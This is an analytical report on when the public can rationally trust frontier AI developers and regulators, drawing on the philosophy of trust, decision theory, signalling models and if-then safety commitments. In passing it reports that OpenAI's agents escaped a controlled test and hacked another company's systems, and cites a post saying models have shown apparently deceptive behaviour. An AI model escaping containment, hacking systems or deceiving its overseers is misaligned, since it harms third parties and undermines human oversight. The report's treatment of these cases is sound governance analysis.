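# Trusting AI developers and governance institutions without verifiable commitments

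## What trust in an institution is, and what kinds of assurance it can give

A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, gives a general assurance when it tells the public "we will develop AI responsibly". It says that it will look after people's welfare but names no particular act. If it says "we will not release a model before publishing its safety tests", it makes a specific commitment, because it names an act (publishing) and a condition (before release). Governments also do both. A minister can promise to keep citizens safe from AI, or promise that inspectors will visit every large developer before the end of the year.

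Philosophers and policy writers disagree about whether a general assurance can ever make it rational to trust whoever gives it. Some hold that people should trust a developer only as far as it makes commitments that outsiders can check. Others think a general assurance can be enough if there is good evidence about the party giving it. Still others would set promises aside and look to the developer's incentives and the law. The disagreement is hard to follow without definitions, because the everyday word "trust" covers several things, and here one can be present without the others.

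### Trust and reliance

To rely on something, in the philosopher Richard Holton's phrase, is to "plan on it happening". People can rely on an alarm clock even while they have doubts about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as reliance with something added. It distinguishes the two using Annette Baier's test, which is that people can feel betrayed when trust fails but are only disappointed when mere reliance does. For example, a person might feel betrayed by a friend who passes on a secret, but not by an alarm clock that breaks.

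Trust also leaves the other party some discretion, meaning freedom to decide how to act where instructions or promises do not settle it. *Risk and Trust* (Nickel and Vaesen, 2012) gives the example of a client who hires a company to dredge a harbour. The client could study the hazards, take out insurance and plan to monitor the stages of the work, or it could count on the company to know the right methods and obey the law. The more the client does of the former, the less it needs to trust the company to do the same job. Some precautions are compatible with trust. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trusts the teenager. But if outsiders could completely verify a commitment at every step, they would have very little need for trust.

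Trust means relying on someone who is free to choose how to act, in such a way that being let down can be a betrayal and not just a disappointment. Scholars disagree about what makes betrayal possible. Katherine Hawley pointed to the trusted party's commitment, Baier to its goodwill, and Russell Hardin to "encapsulated interest", the trusted party's own interest in serving the other's interests because it wants their relationship to continue.

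Most of this literature is about trusting people, which leaves open whether a company can be trusted at all. Karen Jones held that only things with wills can be trusted, but she used "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. Hawley thought we could do without the notion of trust in groups. Paul Faulkner disagrees, and *Empirical and philosophical reflections on trust* discusses the dispute. Unlike an alarm clock, a company can at least make a promise and then decide to break it, so the distinction between trust and reliance is of some use here.

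The practical difference between a friend and a company may matter more. People who know each other can build trust by spending time together, and in a small community they can learn through gossip who has let others down. Alfano and Huijts point out in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance* that such mechanisms are often missing when a person has to decide whether to trust a large institution. Almost no members of the public have met the people who decide when to release a model. Alfano and Huijts describe two substitutes. The institution can disclose its reasoning as well as its decisions, or someone the public already trusts can vouch for it and accept accountability if it fails.

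### Two senses of "warranted"

People usually ask whether trust in a developer is warranted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "warranted" here. Trust can be justified, meaning that it is rational, for instance because the truster has good evidence, or well-grounded, meaning that the trusted party is in fact trustworthy.

Trust can be justified without being well placed, and vice versa. Suppose a customer trusts a developer after reading ten years of favourable audits by competent auditors, but the developer has been forging the records it gave the auditors. The customer's trust is justified but badly placed. If another customer trusts a scrupulous developer because of its pleasant advertising, that trust is unjustified and is well placed only by luck.

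In this report, "warranted trust" means justified trust unless otherwise noted, because people who have to decide today can act only on the evidence they have today. If careful and careless companies would both say "we will develop AI responsibly", and neither would lose anything by saying it, the statement does little to help a listener tell them apart. Any justification for trust has to come from something else the listener knows about the company.

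### Trusting someone to do what?

Hardin described trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. A person may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. In the specific commitment above, B is the developer and X is publishing its tests before it releases the model. "We will develop AI responsibly" does not specify X, so people can interpret it in more than one way.

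One option is to leave out X and say that A simply trusts B. Most philosophers who discuss this "two-place" trust think it derives from the three-part kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a minority view that two-place trust can be more basic, as when an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind. This may well be right about infants, but it offers little guidance to an adult deciding whether to trust a company.

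Hawley proposed that to trust someone in general is to rely on them to meet whatever commitments they have. Applied to a developer, this would mean that the content of a general assurance comes mostly from the developer's other commitments, including those that come with its role. A general assurance from a developer with hardly any other commitments would therefore offer very little.

In *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures at Princeton, Baier (1991) says that a person who invites trust typically gives assurance that the other's welfare is "in good hands", rather than assurance of "some very specific action". On this reading, X is something like "look after my welfare in this matter, by whatever means you judge best". The truster also agrees to wait before asking for an account. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) starts from a similarly broad definition, in which A trusts B if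 A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Alfano and Huijts treat trust as always relative to a domain, so X need not cover everything. A person might trust a developer with the safety of its releases but not with the privacy of conversations.

This seems the best reading of what developers mean by such statements, but it makes them harder to judge than the specific commitment. Whether the tests came out before the model is a matter of fact, but two informed people can look at the same release and disagree about whether the company developed the model responsibly. One may think the company should have waited, and the other that an early release gave defenders time to find flaws. It is also unclear whose welfare the company has promised to look after. Baier described someone who invites the trust of a particular person, whereas a developer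 addresses both patients who may gain from new medicines and workers who may lose their jobs, and no single policy will serve all of them equally well.

### Specific promises and verifiable promises

A promise is specific if it names an act, but it is verifiable only if someone independent of the promiser can find out whether the promiser kept it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has wording that fits every combination of the two. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page agreement on safety controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The examples below paraphrase the wording printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases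 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| | Outsiders can check it | Outsiders cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Names an act** | The company will designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls. | The company will empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work. |
| **Names no act** | The company will ensure that its models do not hack other systems. | The company will develop its technology safely and in a way that builds trust. |

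The promise about the internal team is quite definite, and an employee could say whether the company has kept it. But outsiders see neither what the team finds nor what managers do about it. The same would be true of a promise to stop a training run as soon as an internal test reached a certain score. However precisely the company specified the score, outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept the promise, because the run, the test and the stopping would all happen inside the company.

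The promise about hacking, by contrast, specifies a result and leaves the company free to choose the means. Outsiders can sometimes tell from the result whether the company kept its promise. A single discovered break-in shows that it failed, but a year without one may only mean that nobody noticed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

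The board committee belongs in the checkable cell because a company can publish its members' names, and a journalist can then look into their ties to the company. So does the promise to publish tests before release, which anyone can check by comparing two dates. But such checks establish only narrow facts. A company could keep its promise to the letter by publishing two pages of trivial tests the day before a release. Items can also move between the columns. The signers of the accord also agreed to work with an external auditor, who could in principle look at the internal team's work, though the public would then have to decide whether to trust the auditor.

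### How probable must good conduct be?

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compared placing trust to placing a bet. One of his examples is a London banker who committed £200,000 based on a telephone call from a Norwegian shipowner, with no contract signed. The banker knew what he could lose and roughly what he could gain, but he had to estimate the chance that the shipowner would repay.

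Let G be what the truster gains if the other party honours the trust, L what the truster loses if it does not, and p the probability that it does. Relying then has an expected value of

pG − (1 − p)L.

Not relying is worth zero. Relying is therefore the better choice when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G, which is how Coleman wrote the rule. Rearranged, it says to rely only if

p > L/(G + L).

If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain (L = 9G), p has to be above 0.9, so the truster can tolerate fewer than one betrayal in ten. If the loss is 999 times the gain (L = 999G), p has to be above 0.999, and the truster can tolerate fewer than one in a thousand.

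The second figure is much harder to support with evidence than the first. If a developer has a 0.9 probability of doing what it is trusted to do on each occasion, the chance that it does so 29 times in a row is a little under 5 percent, so an unbroken record of that length is fair evidence that the true probability is higher. Equally good evidence for a probability above 0.999 requires an unbroken record of roughly 3,000 occasions. No developer has made anything like 3,000 decisions about releasing a frontier model. Even if one had, the calculation assumes that the next occasion will resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last. When the stakes are this lopsided, a good record cannot justify trust by itself.

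Coleman's rule also assumes that the truster is not averse to risk. Someone who especially dreads large losses should demand a higher p. Coleman added that p is often the least known of the three quantities, and that people look for information to move their estimate well above or below the threshold. A vague assurance makes this harder, because p is the probability that the other party does X, which nobody can estimate well without knowing what counts as doing X.

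The value of p also depends on the stakes. Nickel and Vaesen observe that where more is at stake, the trusted party often has more reason not to perform as expected. A developer gives up far more by holding back its most valuable model than by publishing a document, so a good record of publishing documents is weak evidence about whether it would hold back the model.

### Exposure without consent

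Unlike Coleman's banker, the public cannot say no to frontier AI. A person who has never used a chatbot may still have medical records on a server that an AI agent breaks into, and the company whose systems OpenAI's agents entered could not have agreed to a test it did not know about. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* touches on this point when it discusses people whose loan applications are scored by an AI model, and refers to their trust in the model only "if they have a choice" about its use.

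Exposure of this sort is not trust. Nickel and Vaesen do not count it as trust when a person relies on another only because of coercion or a lack of alternatives, and people sometimes have to depend on those they distrust. So a developer cannot take the public's exposure to its models as a sign of trust. The decision rule does not fit the situation either, because it compares relying on someone with opting out and losing nothing, and nobody can opt out of the risks that other people's use of AI creates.

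Trust can guide the choices that remain, each of which carries different gains and losses. Someone deciding whether to use a product could get help with their work, but could also get bad advice or have their data leaked. If they fear a catastrophe caused by AI, cancelling one subscription will hardly change its probability, so the catastrophe barely adds to the possible loss from this decision. Someone deciding whether to work for a developer would lend it their skill and reputation, and can later withdraw them. The Straits Times reported that a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit in September 2026 over concern that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. An investor depends on a company to use money wisely and can usually lose no more than the amount invested. Investors may reasonably trust a company to make a profit without having any opinion about its safety tests.

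The broadest choice is whether to support regulation or leave the developer its discretion. G is what society gains by leaving the developer alone, perhaps faster medical research, and L is the harm that a rule would have prevented. A ratio like 999 to 1 could arise here, which is why a person can, without contradiction, use a developer's chatbot every day and vote to regulate the developer.

Americans seem to reason in roughly this way. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026, people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) connects that doubt with a wider call for government restrictions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 percent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials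 to play a major role in setting safety standards. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for independent safety standards. These figures measure how much people trust the companies, not how much trust the evidence would justify.

Someone who distrusts AI companies does not necessarily trust the state. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll that found little confidence in either of the main American parties to manage AI. A voter who wants a regulator to take over some of the developers' discretion has to trust the regulator as well as the developers.

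## The case for trusting only specific commitments that can be checked

By 2020, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers needed to do more to earn trust. The principles were not binding, it was often unclear what actions they required, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its own. Several of the paper's 59 authors worked at OpenAI, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers' trust in aircraft manufacturers does not come from publicity campaigns about safety.

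A year later, in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) described a gap between the "what" and the "how" of such principles. A company may say it will protect privacy, for example, without saying what it will do with anyone's data. They looked for ways developers could earn trust "if they are trustworthy". That condition matters because a mechanism that careless developers could satisfy as easily as careful ones would be useless.

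Neither group said that people should trust only checkable commitments, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims cannot be verified. But their complaint suggests that people should trust a developer only to do the specific things it has committed to, and only where outsiders can check. The arguments for this stricter view concern what a general assurance rules out, what a developer gives up by making it, and whether anyone can enforce it.

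### What would count as breaking it?

Brundage and colleagues list some claims that a developer might make, including that it will follow the data protocols it has specified and that it will act broadly in line with society's interests. An inspector could test the first claim by comparing the protocols with the developer's records, but it is hard to say what would refute the second. The developer could justify releasing a powerful model early by citing society's interest in access to new tools, or justify holding it back by citing society's interest in caution.

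A company that knowingly sold a weapon to terrorists would break the second claim, but the decisions people worry about are rarely that flagrant. A third claim on the list, that the developer will not make or sell systems "intended to cause harm", only concerns intentions, so no amount of carelessness would break it.

If almost any conduct counts as responsible, the probability p in Coleman's decision rule is close to 1 for every developer, so knowing p doesn't help anyone predict what a developer will do.

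A developer can make a general assurance easier to check by breaking it into specific claims. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use a method called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI. The company starts with a broad claim, such as that it built a system according to its principles. It divides this into narrower claims, perhaps that a named team tested the system for a named flaw, and attaches evidence to each. It also has to write down the argument that leads from the narrow claims to the broad one. Critics who accept all the evidence can still dispute that argument, for example by pointing out a danger that none of the narrow claims covers. The case for trusting the company then rests mostly on the specific claims rather than the original assurance.

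### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out when such messages can convey information in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows something and another has to act on what the first one says.

To adapt their worked example, suppose that a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants its rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer wants them less strict by a fixed amount, say 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the rules' actual strictness and the strictness it wants. The developer can't credibly report the exact danger, because if the regulator believed such reports, the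 developer would understate the danger.

The developer can still send a cruder message. Suppose it says only whether the danger is above or below 0.7, and the regulator responds with a strictness of 0.85 or 0.35, the midpoint of the reported range. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Developers on either side of that point do better by telling the truth. But if the developer wants the rules to be laxer by 0.25 or more, the regulator can learn nothing from any message.

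Cheap talk can be informative when the two parties want nearly the same thing, but it becomes less so as their interests diverge. The strict view therefore depends on developers' interests differing substantially from the public's, at least on how closely to supervise developers. That seems plausible, since careless developers want people's trust as much as careful ones do and can give the same assurance just as easily.

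Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows how a costly message can be credible when a free one would not be. In a simple version of his model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1. That much education costs the more productive workers 0.75, so they get it, but it costs the less productive workers 1.5, so they don't. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, even though education in this model doesn't make anyone more productive. This would not work if education cost both groups the same.

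A promise to publish safety tests before releasing a model can work in a similar way. A careful developer would have run the tests anyway, while a careless one has to start running them and may then have to delay its release or publish embarrassing results. But this promise is as easy to make as a general assurance. The burden comes only later, and a careless developer can avoid it if nobody checks. On the strict view, commitments should therefore be verifiable as well as specific.

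### How much should a passed check change someone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let T mean that the developer is trustworthy and E be some piece of evidence. Then

P(T | E) = P(E | T)P(T) / [P(E | T)P(T) + P(E | not T)P(not T)].

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The person in the example starts out thinking a developer is 50 percent likely to be trustworthy. The last two rows each start from the 60 percent reached in the specific commitment row.

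| Evidence | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Probability of trustworthiness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a general assurance | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Makes a specific commitment | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Then passes a check | 95% | 40% | about 78% |
| Or fails the check | 5% | 60% | about 11% |

The general assurance doesn't change how much the person should trust the developer, because trustworthy and untrustworthy developers both give it. The specific commitment is weak evidence that the developer is trustworthy, because some untrustworthy developers are put off making it. Most still make it, perhaps because they expect the checks to be lax. The person learns more from the check than from the commitment, and learns the most if the developer fails it.

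Even a 78 percent probability that a developer is trustworthy may be too low to justify relying on it. Suppose that a trustworthy developer would always do what people count on and an untrustworthy one never would. Someone who stands to lose nine times what they could gain should then rely on the developer only if the probability is above 90 percent. Two more passed checks would raise it to about 95 percent if each were as hard for an untrustworthy developer to pass as the first. They would probably be easier, because the 40 percent of untrustworthy developers that passed the first check may have learned how to satisfy the inspectors. Passing is therefore stronger evidence when the checks are varied and unannounced.

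### Holding a developer to account

Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot hold developers to account when their conduct departs from their principles, and that this leads to accusations of "ethics washing". Suppose a company promised to publish its tests before a release but published them a week after it. A journalist can state the breach in one sentence, and the company can't dispute it. If the company had only promised to be responsible, the journalist would first have to persuade readers that publishing late was irresponsible, and the company would have its own experts to dispute that.

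Accountability also gives a developer a reason to behave well, as long as breaking its commitments has consequences for it. Avin and colleagues say that evidence of good conduct carries more weight where failures have meaningful consequences. Rival developers would also feel less pressure to cut corners to keep up if each could see that the others were keeping their safety commitments.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, Brundage and colleagues themselves think that a code of ethics can be valuable, because a developer that adopts one accepts that critics may judge it by those criteria. If a company has promised to protect privacy, its critics need not argue about whether privacy matters. Second, the comparison with airlines does not show that specific promises are necessary. Aircraft manufacturers answer to inspectors and courts under laws that apply regardless of what the manufacturers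 have promised, and few passengers could name any commitment a manufacturer has made.

### Does trust itself require a commitment?

Katherine Hawley's account of trust appears to lend the strict view some support. She held that we trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but do not rely on them to meet it. Without a commitment, neither trust nor distrust applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but this is not trust, because nobody undertook to feed him.

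But Hawley used "commitment" very broadly, to include commitments that are implicit, that come with a role, or that the person who has them might not welcome. Metapsychology's *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of her book of that name, explains that many of our commitments come from social conventions and mutual expectations. Festenstein (2020), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, applies a similar account to politicians and officials, whose roles commit them to things they never explicitly pledged. It would be odd if only people in government had such commitments. A company that sells a potentially dangerous product plausibly has a commitment not to be reckless with it, even if it has never published a promise.

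Hawley's definition does not require a commitment to specify an act or be checkable by outsiders. Her account also describes what trust is, but not when the evidence justifies it. So one can accept her whole account and still reject the strict view.

Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, objects that Hawley's definition counts some cases as distrust that are not. In his example, a shopper knows that an online retailer has promised to deliver by Christmas and is confident that it will, but she buys from a local shop because she likes to support local businesses. She believes the retailer has made a commitment and does not rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts it, which is clearly wrong. Tallant would count it as distrust only if she held back because she doubted the retailer. He would also say that she trusts the retailer if she believes she could rely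 on it to deliver if she ordered. This amendment is useful for AI because a voter who wants the same rules for every developer may simply think rules should be general, and this does not show that she distrusts any particular company.

Matthew Bennett's objection in *Trusting groups* (2023) is a bigger problem for the strict view. A friend promises to come to the pub and then forgets, but she turns up because she happens to make the same promise to someone else in the same party. She has done what she promised, but this is no evidence that she is trustworthy. Bennett concludes that trusting someone means expecting their commitment to motivate them, which Hawley's account does not require.

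Developers can also keep promises by accident. Suppose a company promises not to release a model until it has finished its safety tests, and a chip shortage then delays the release for three months, by which time the tests are done. An inspector would record that the company kept its promise, but an untrustworthy developer would have passed too, so by Bayes' rule the pass should not raise anyone's confidence. A check is good evidence of trustworthiness only if the developer had some temptation to break the promise. Avin and colleagues leave motives mostly outside their scope and do not settle how to tell whether a developer was tempted.

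In *Demoralising Trust*, Bennett (2021) also allows the relevant commitment to be to a value or a project. He imagines trusting a fellow organiser to run a good conference because she cares about conferences, and expecting more from her than her duties require. He thinks organisations can have commitments of this kind, although he remarks that large companies often claim values to improve their image. A sincere general assurance might express such a commitment. A defender of the strict view has to reply that a listener can't tell from the words whether the assurance is sincere.

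People who follow the strict view may not be trusting anyone at all. Bennett describes residents who suspect a local factory of polluting their water. They can take the company at its word, read the evidence it submits to the regulator, or test the waste water themselves. Those who test the water do not need the company to be trustworthy. He also observes that people often ask for an explicit promise where trust is lacking. A holder of the strict view can accept this, since the residents want clean water. But this means the view works best where trust is least needed, and has less to offer about what happens between tests.

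### The reasoning behind if-then commitments

The if-then commitment is the best-developed attempt to write specific commitments for frontier AI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky (2024) used the same formula in a follow-up that December and reported significant interest in it from industry leaders and governments.

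Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person with no relevant expertise so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. If a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or keep the model.

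Much of the appeal is that people can agree on the commitment without agreeing on when, or whether, this capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year gets safeguards next year, and someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign the same document because they expect it to cost little more than some tests. Developers of harmless models don't have to pay for elaborate protection. Developers who expect to reach the tripwire in a few years know what they need to build by then, and test designers know what to test for. Karnofsky also saw voluntary commitments as prototypes that governments could learn from before writing regulations.

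The "if" in such a commitment is hard to check. Nobody will run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and an AI model to see whether they could make a weapon, so testers use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly at these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore recommended leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when the capability seems near. He doubted that anyone would ever be able to rule out the capability completely.

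The "then" can also be vague. When Karnofsky was writing, Google DeepMind's framework described dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose safeguards case by case, which attached a specific condition to something close to a general assurance. OpenAI and Anthropic had tied safeguards to capability levels more definitely, and Anthropic had committed to pausing where necessary, a commitment it dropped in 2026.

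Karnofsky did not think voluntary promises would hold back companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. He expected the scheme to need external auditors and eventually regulation. In the meantime, he was willing to let developers include an escape clause releasing them if a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. This is more honest than a promise that the developer would break under pressure. But if the developer decides for itself when a rival is close enough, outsiders can no longer predict from the text what it will do.

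### Keeping every commitment and still doing harm

A developer could publish its tests on time, pass its audits and guard its models well. One of its chatbots could still gradually persuade thousands of lonely users to stop taking their medication, because nobody had thought to test for this. People would die even though the developer had kept every commitment on its list.

Karnofsky largely concedes the point about if-then commitments. He says they suit large, discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how easily a list can miss something. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if an AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since done this or come close.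 No company published a policy of this kind until late 2023, so there was no such commitment to break. The post proposes that developers act as though they had made it.

No list can anticipate everything, so adding the latest disaster to it is a poor reply. A better reply is that the people in the example had good reason to trust the developer to publish its tests, which it did, but not to trust it with their medication. A general assurance would not have given them that reason, since a careless developer would have offered one too. The gap in the list is a reason to be wary of the developer in everything the list leaves out, and perhaps to want a law covering those things. Brundage and colleagues make much the same point when they warn that verification is insufficient by itself and that governments and standards bodies must also align developers' incentives with the public interest.

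Specific commitments can also help with unforeseen harms if they require a developer to look for problems or report them. A developer could promise to report every serious incident within a week, or to pay outsiders who find flaws, as Twitter did in 2021 for biases in its image-cropping software. Avin and colleagues note that a developer is reluctant to report its own failures while its rivals keep quiet about theirs, and suggest that a third party could collect the reports and remove the names. Some safeguards protect against many dangers. Karnofsky's example is strong security, which makes a model harder to steal whatever the thief wants it for.

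This reply seems right about what people have reason to believe, but it gives them limited protection. A report that arrives a week after a catastrophe is of little use to the victims, and people told not to trust the developer beyond its listed commitments are still exposed to whatever else it does. Even under the reporting commitment, somebody at the company has to decide which incidents are serious.

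## The case that a general assurance can be enough

Annette Baier thought that leaving decisions to others, such as which incidents count as serious, is a large part of trust. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the fact that nobody can look after everything they care about alone. People need help to raise children, stay healthy and guard their property, and anyone in a position to help can also do harm. On her analysis, to trust others is to let them use some discretion in taking care of something one cares about. She counts firms and nations among those we can trust in this way.

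If she is right, a list of named acts leaves out much of what people need from a developer, which is good judgment in situations the list doesn't cover. Baier also thinks sticking to the rules can be a sign of carelessness. She imagines someone who has promised to help her move house and arrives on time, having left his suddenly sick mother to look after herself. Baier would accept no more promises from him, even though he kept this one. In her Tanner Lectures, she criticises university administrators who respond to every budget crisis by cutting all departments equally. They are predictable only because they have stopped thinking about what the university needs. The same criticism could be made of a developer that ran every test on its published list and released its model on schedule while its engineers worried about a danger not on the list.

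### Does the trusted party need goodwill?

For Baier, trust differs from reliance because it depends on the other party's goodwill. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper to guard his food against poisoners because he wants to make a profit. They trust him if they also count on him to want them unharmed. Trusting him leaves them vulnerable to ill will they do not expect. Giving the trusted person discretion increases the danger, because someone who abuses it can pass the harm off as an honest mistake.

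Goodwill is not sufficient for trustworthiness, as Baier herself recognised. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better may have goodwill, but he was not entrusted with decorating the room. Relying on someone's goodwill is not sufficient for trust either. Cogley points out in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* that a trickster can rely on his victim's goodwill to make a scheme work without trusting the victim.

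Goodwill doesn't seem necessary either. A patient can trust a surgeon who dislikes her if he takes enough pride in his work. Bennett lists several accounts of trust that replace goodwill with another motive, such as integrity, a sense of moral obligation, or responsiveness to someone's dependence on you. Baier's account of when trust is rational is also less demanding than her definition of trust suggests. She says a person can sensibly trust someone with mixed motives, as long as the motives for keeping faith will outweigh the others.

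A general assurance can be enough if a company understands what people have entrusted to it and has some motive that reliably outweighs the temptation to cut corners. That motive doesn't have to be fondness for the public, which makes the case for general assurances easier to make.

### Why nobody can write complete instructions

In *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, Shemmer (2025) argues that no one can fully specify an entrusted task. In the paper's example, Limor asks Deedee to deliver a package to the Clarkes at 39 Marlborough Road. Deedee may find that the Clarkes have moved to number 45, or to Dubai. A house-sitter may offer to take the package, or the person at the door may look like a burglar. A trembling child may answer the door and say her parents should have come home last night. Limor cannot list all these possibilities, let alone the further facts that would affect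 the right response to each, such as a bus strike or a storm.

Any rule simple enough to state in advance will give a terrible result in some situation. Suppose the sender gives Deedee a catch-all rule, "if you can't deliver the package, bring it back to me". Deedee then returns to her car and finds that someone has attached a time bomb to the package, with just enough time left to get it to Limor's house before it explodes. Following the rule would mean delivering the bomb to Limor.

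Even if only twenty yes-or-no facts could each affect what a developer ought to do, a policy with a separate entry for every combination would need more than a million entries. It would still not cover a twenty-first fact that nobody had thought of.

A defender of specific commitments can accept all this and conclude that people should trust a developer only in the cases its commitments cover. But somebody, often the developer, has to act in the other cases. Shemmer asks what a trustworthy person does in those cases. He considers five possible standards and rejects the first four.

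1. **Any action is as trustworthy as any other.** Limor, who lives in Tokyo, asks Deedee to buy an expensive bouquet for Samir in Jerusalem. Samir dies before Deedee can deliver it and the florist has closed down, so she throws the flowers away and goes to the cinema. She could have offered them to Samir's children or given them to charity, and either would have been more trustworthy.
2. **Complete the task as far as possible.** A boss wants four fancy pastries for four important guests, but the only bakery has three left. Buying three would offend one of the guests, so it is better to buy none.
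3. **Do what morality requires.** In *The Godfather*, Michael Corleone sends Al Neri to kill a rival. If a police car prevented the murder, morality would tell Neri to reveal the plot, but this would not make him trustworthy to Corleone. Morality may also permit several options, and then the truster's preferences should help to decide between them.
4. **Do whatever is best for the truster's well-being.** Limor, who is isolating with Covid, asks for yogurt with 3 percent fat, and the shop has only fat-free and 5 percent. Deedee learns that Limor would prefer the 5 percent but buys the fat-free because it is healthier. Shemmer thinks that she acts in an untrustworthy way even if she is right about Limor's health.
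5. **Do what the truster would have wanted, to achieve her aim, if she had thought about the situation.**

Shemmer adopts the last standard, with two refinements. One deals with trusters who would want something foolish. Shemmer says the trusted person should correct their wishes only in the ways they would have wanted when handing over the task. Suppose Dora, already drunk, gives Frieda her car keys until the end of a party and says she will stop drinking, but is even drunker when she asks for them back. Frieda should keep the keys, because Dora would probably have wanted Frieda to correct a reckless wish that could kill her. Following the wishes of a wiser Dora would give the same result, but that standard would allow too much in other cases. Suppose a friend who has agreed to post your application for a philosophy job finds the postbox destroyed, reasons that a wiser you would avoid an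 academic career, and shreds the application. Under Shemmer's rule he should not do this, because you would not have wanted his help with your ambitions.

The other refinement limits how much the truster can demand. If Deedee agrees to take a package three miles and then learns the address is forty miles away, she can refuse without being untrustworthy if she would have refused a forty-mile trip at the start. Her hypothetical refusal has to be rational given what she cares about, and it can't be based on prejudice against Limor. It can also be based on later changes, such as a broken leg. If Limor's first choice would be too onerous, Deedee should do whatever Limor would have wanted most among the remaining options.

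### A danger that no policy foresaw

Suppose a developer has assured the public that it will look after their safety, and that its policies cover weapons, hacking and fraud. Thousands of homes and factories start using its model to decide when to draw electricity. An engineer notices that all the copies react to a price change in the same second, and that on a cold evening this could black out a region. Each copy is doing what its owner asked, and no policy mentions electricity grids.

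No policy applies, but the developer cannot reasonably say that it may therefore do as it likes, and rerunning the listed tests would achieve nothing. If it followed the well-being standard, it might fix the fault quietly to avoid alarming anyone. By Shemmer's preferred standard, it should ask what the people who accepted its assurance would have wanted. Almost all of them would have wanted it to warn the grid operators immediately and restrict this use of the model until it had a solution, even if it lost some customers as a result.

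Most people know little about electricity grids, and would presumably want the developer to act on the facts rather than on their mistaken beliefs. They would be less happy if it corrected their priorities, for example by deciding for them that cheap electricity was worth an occasional blackout.

The limit on onerous demands is more problematic. Suppose the only safe response is to withdraw the model everywhere, which would cost the company half its revenue. The company might truthfully say that it would never have agreed to this when it gave its assurance. By Shemmer's test, refusing would then not make it less trustworthy. He says the company is under more pressure to comply if it should have known that nobody would have trusted it on those terms, but even then he doesn't require it to comply. This seems too lenient towards a company that invited trust in general terms without stating its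 reservations. A developer could avoid the problem by saying in advance which sacrifices it would not make.

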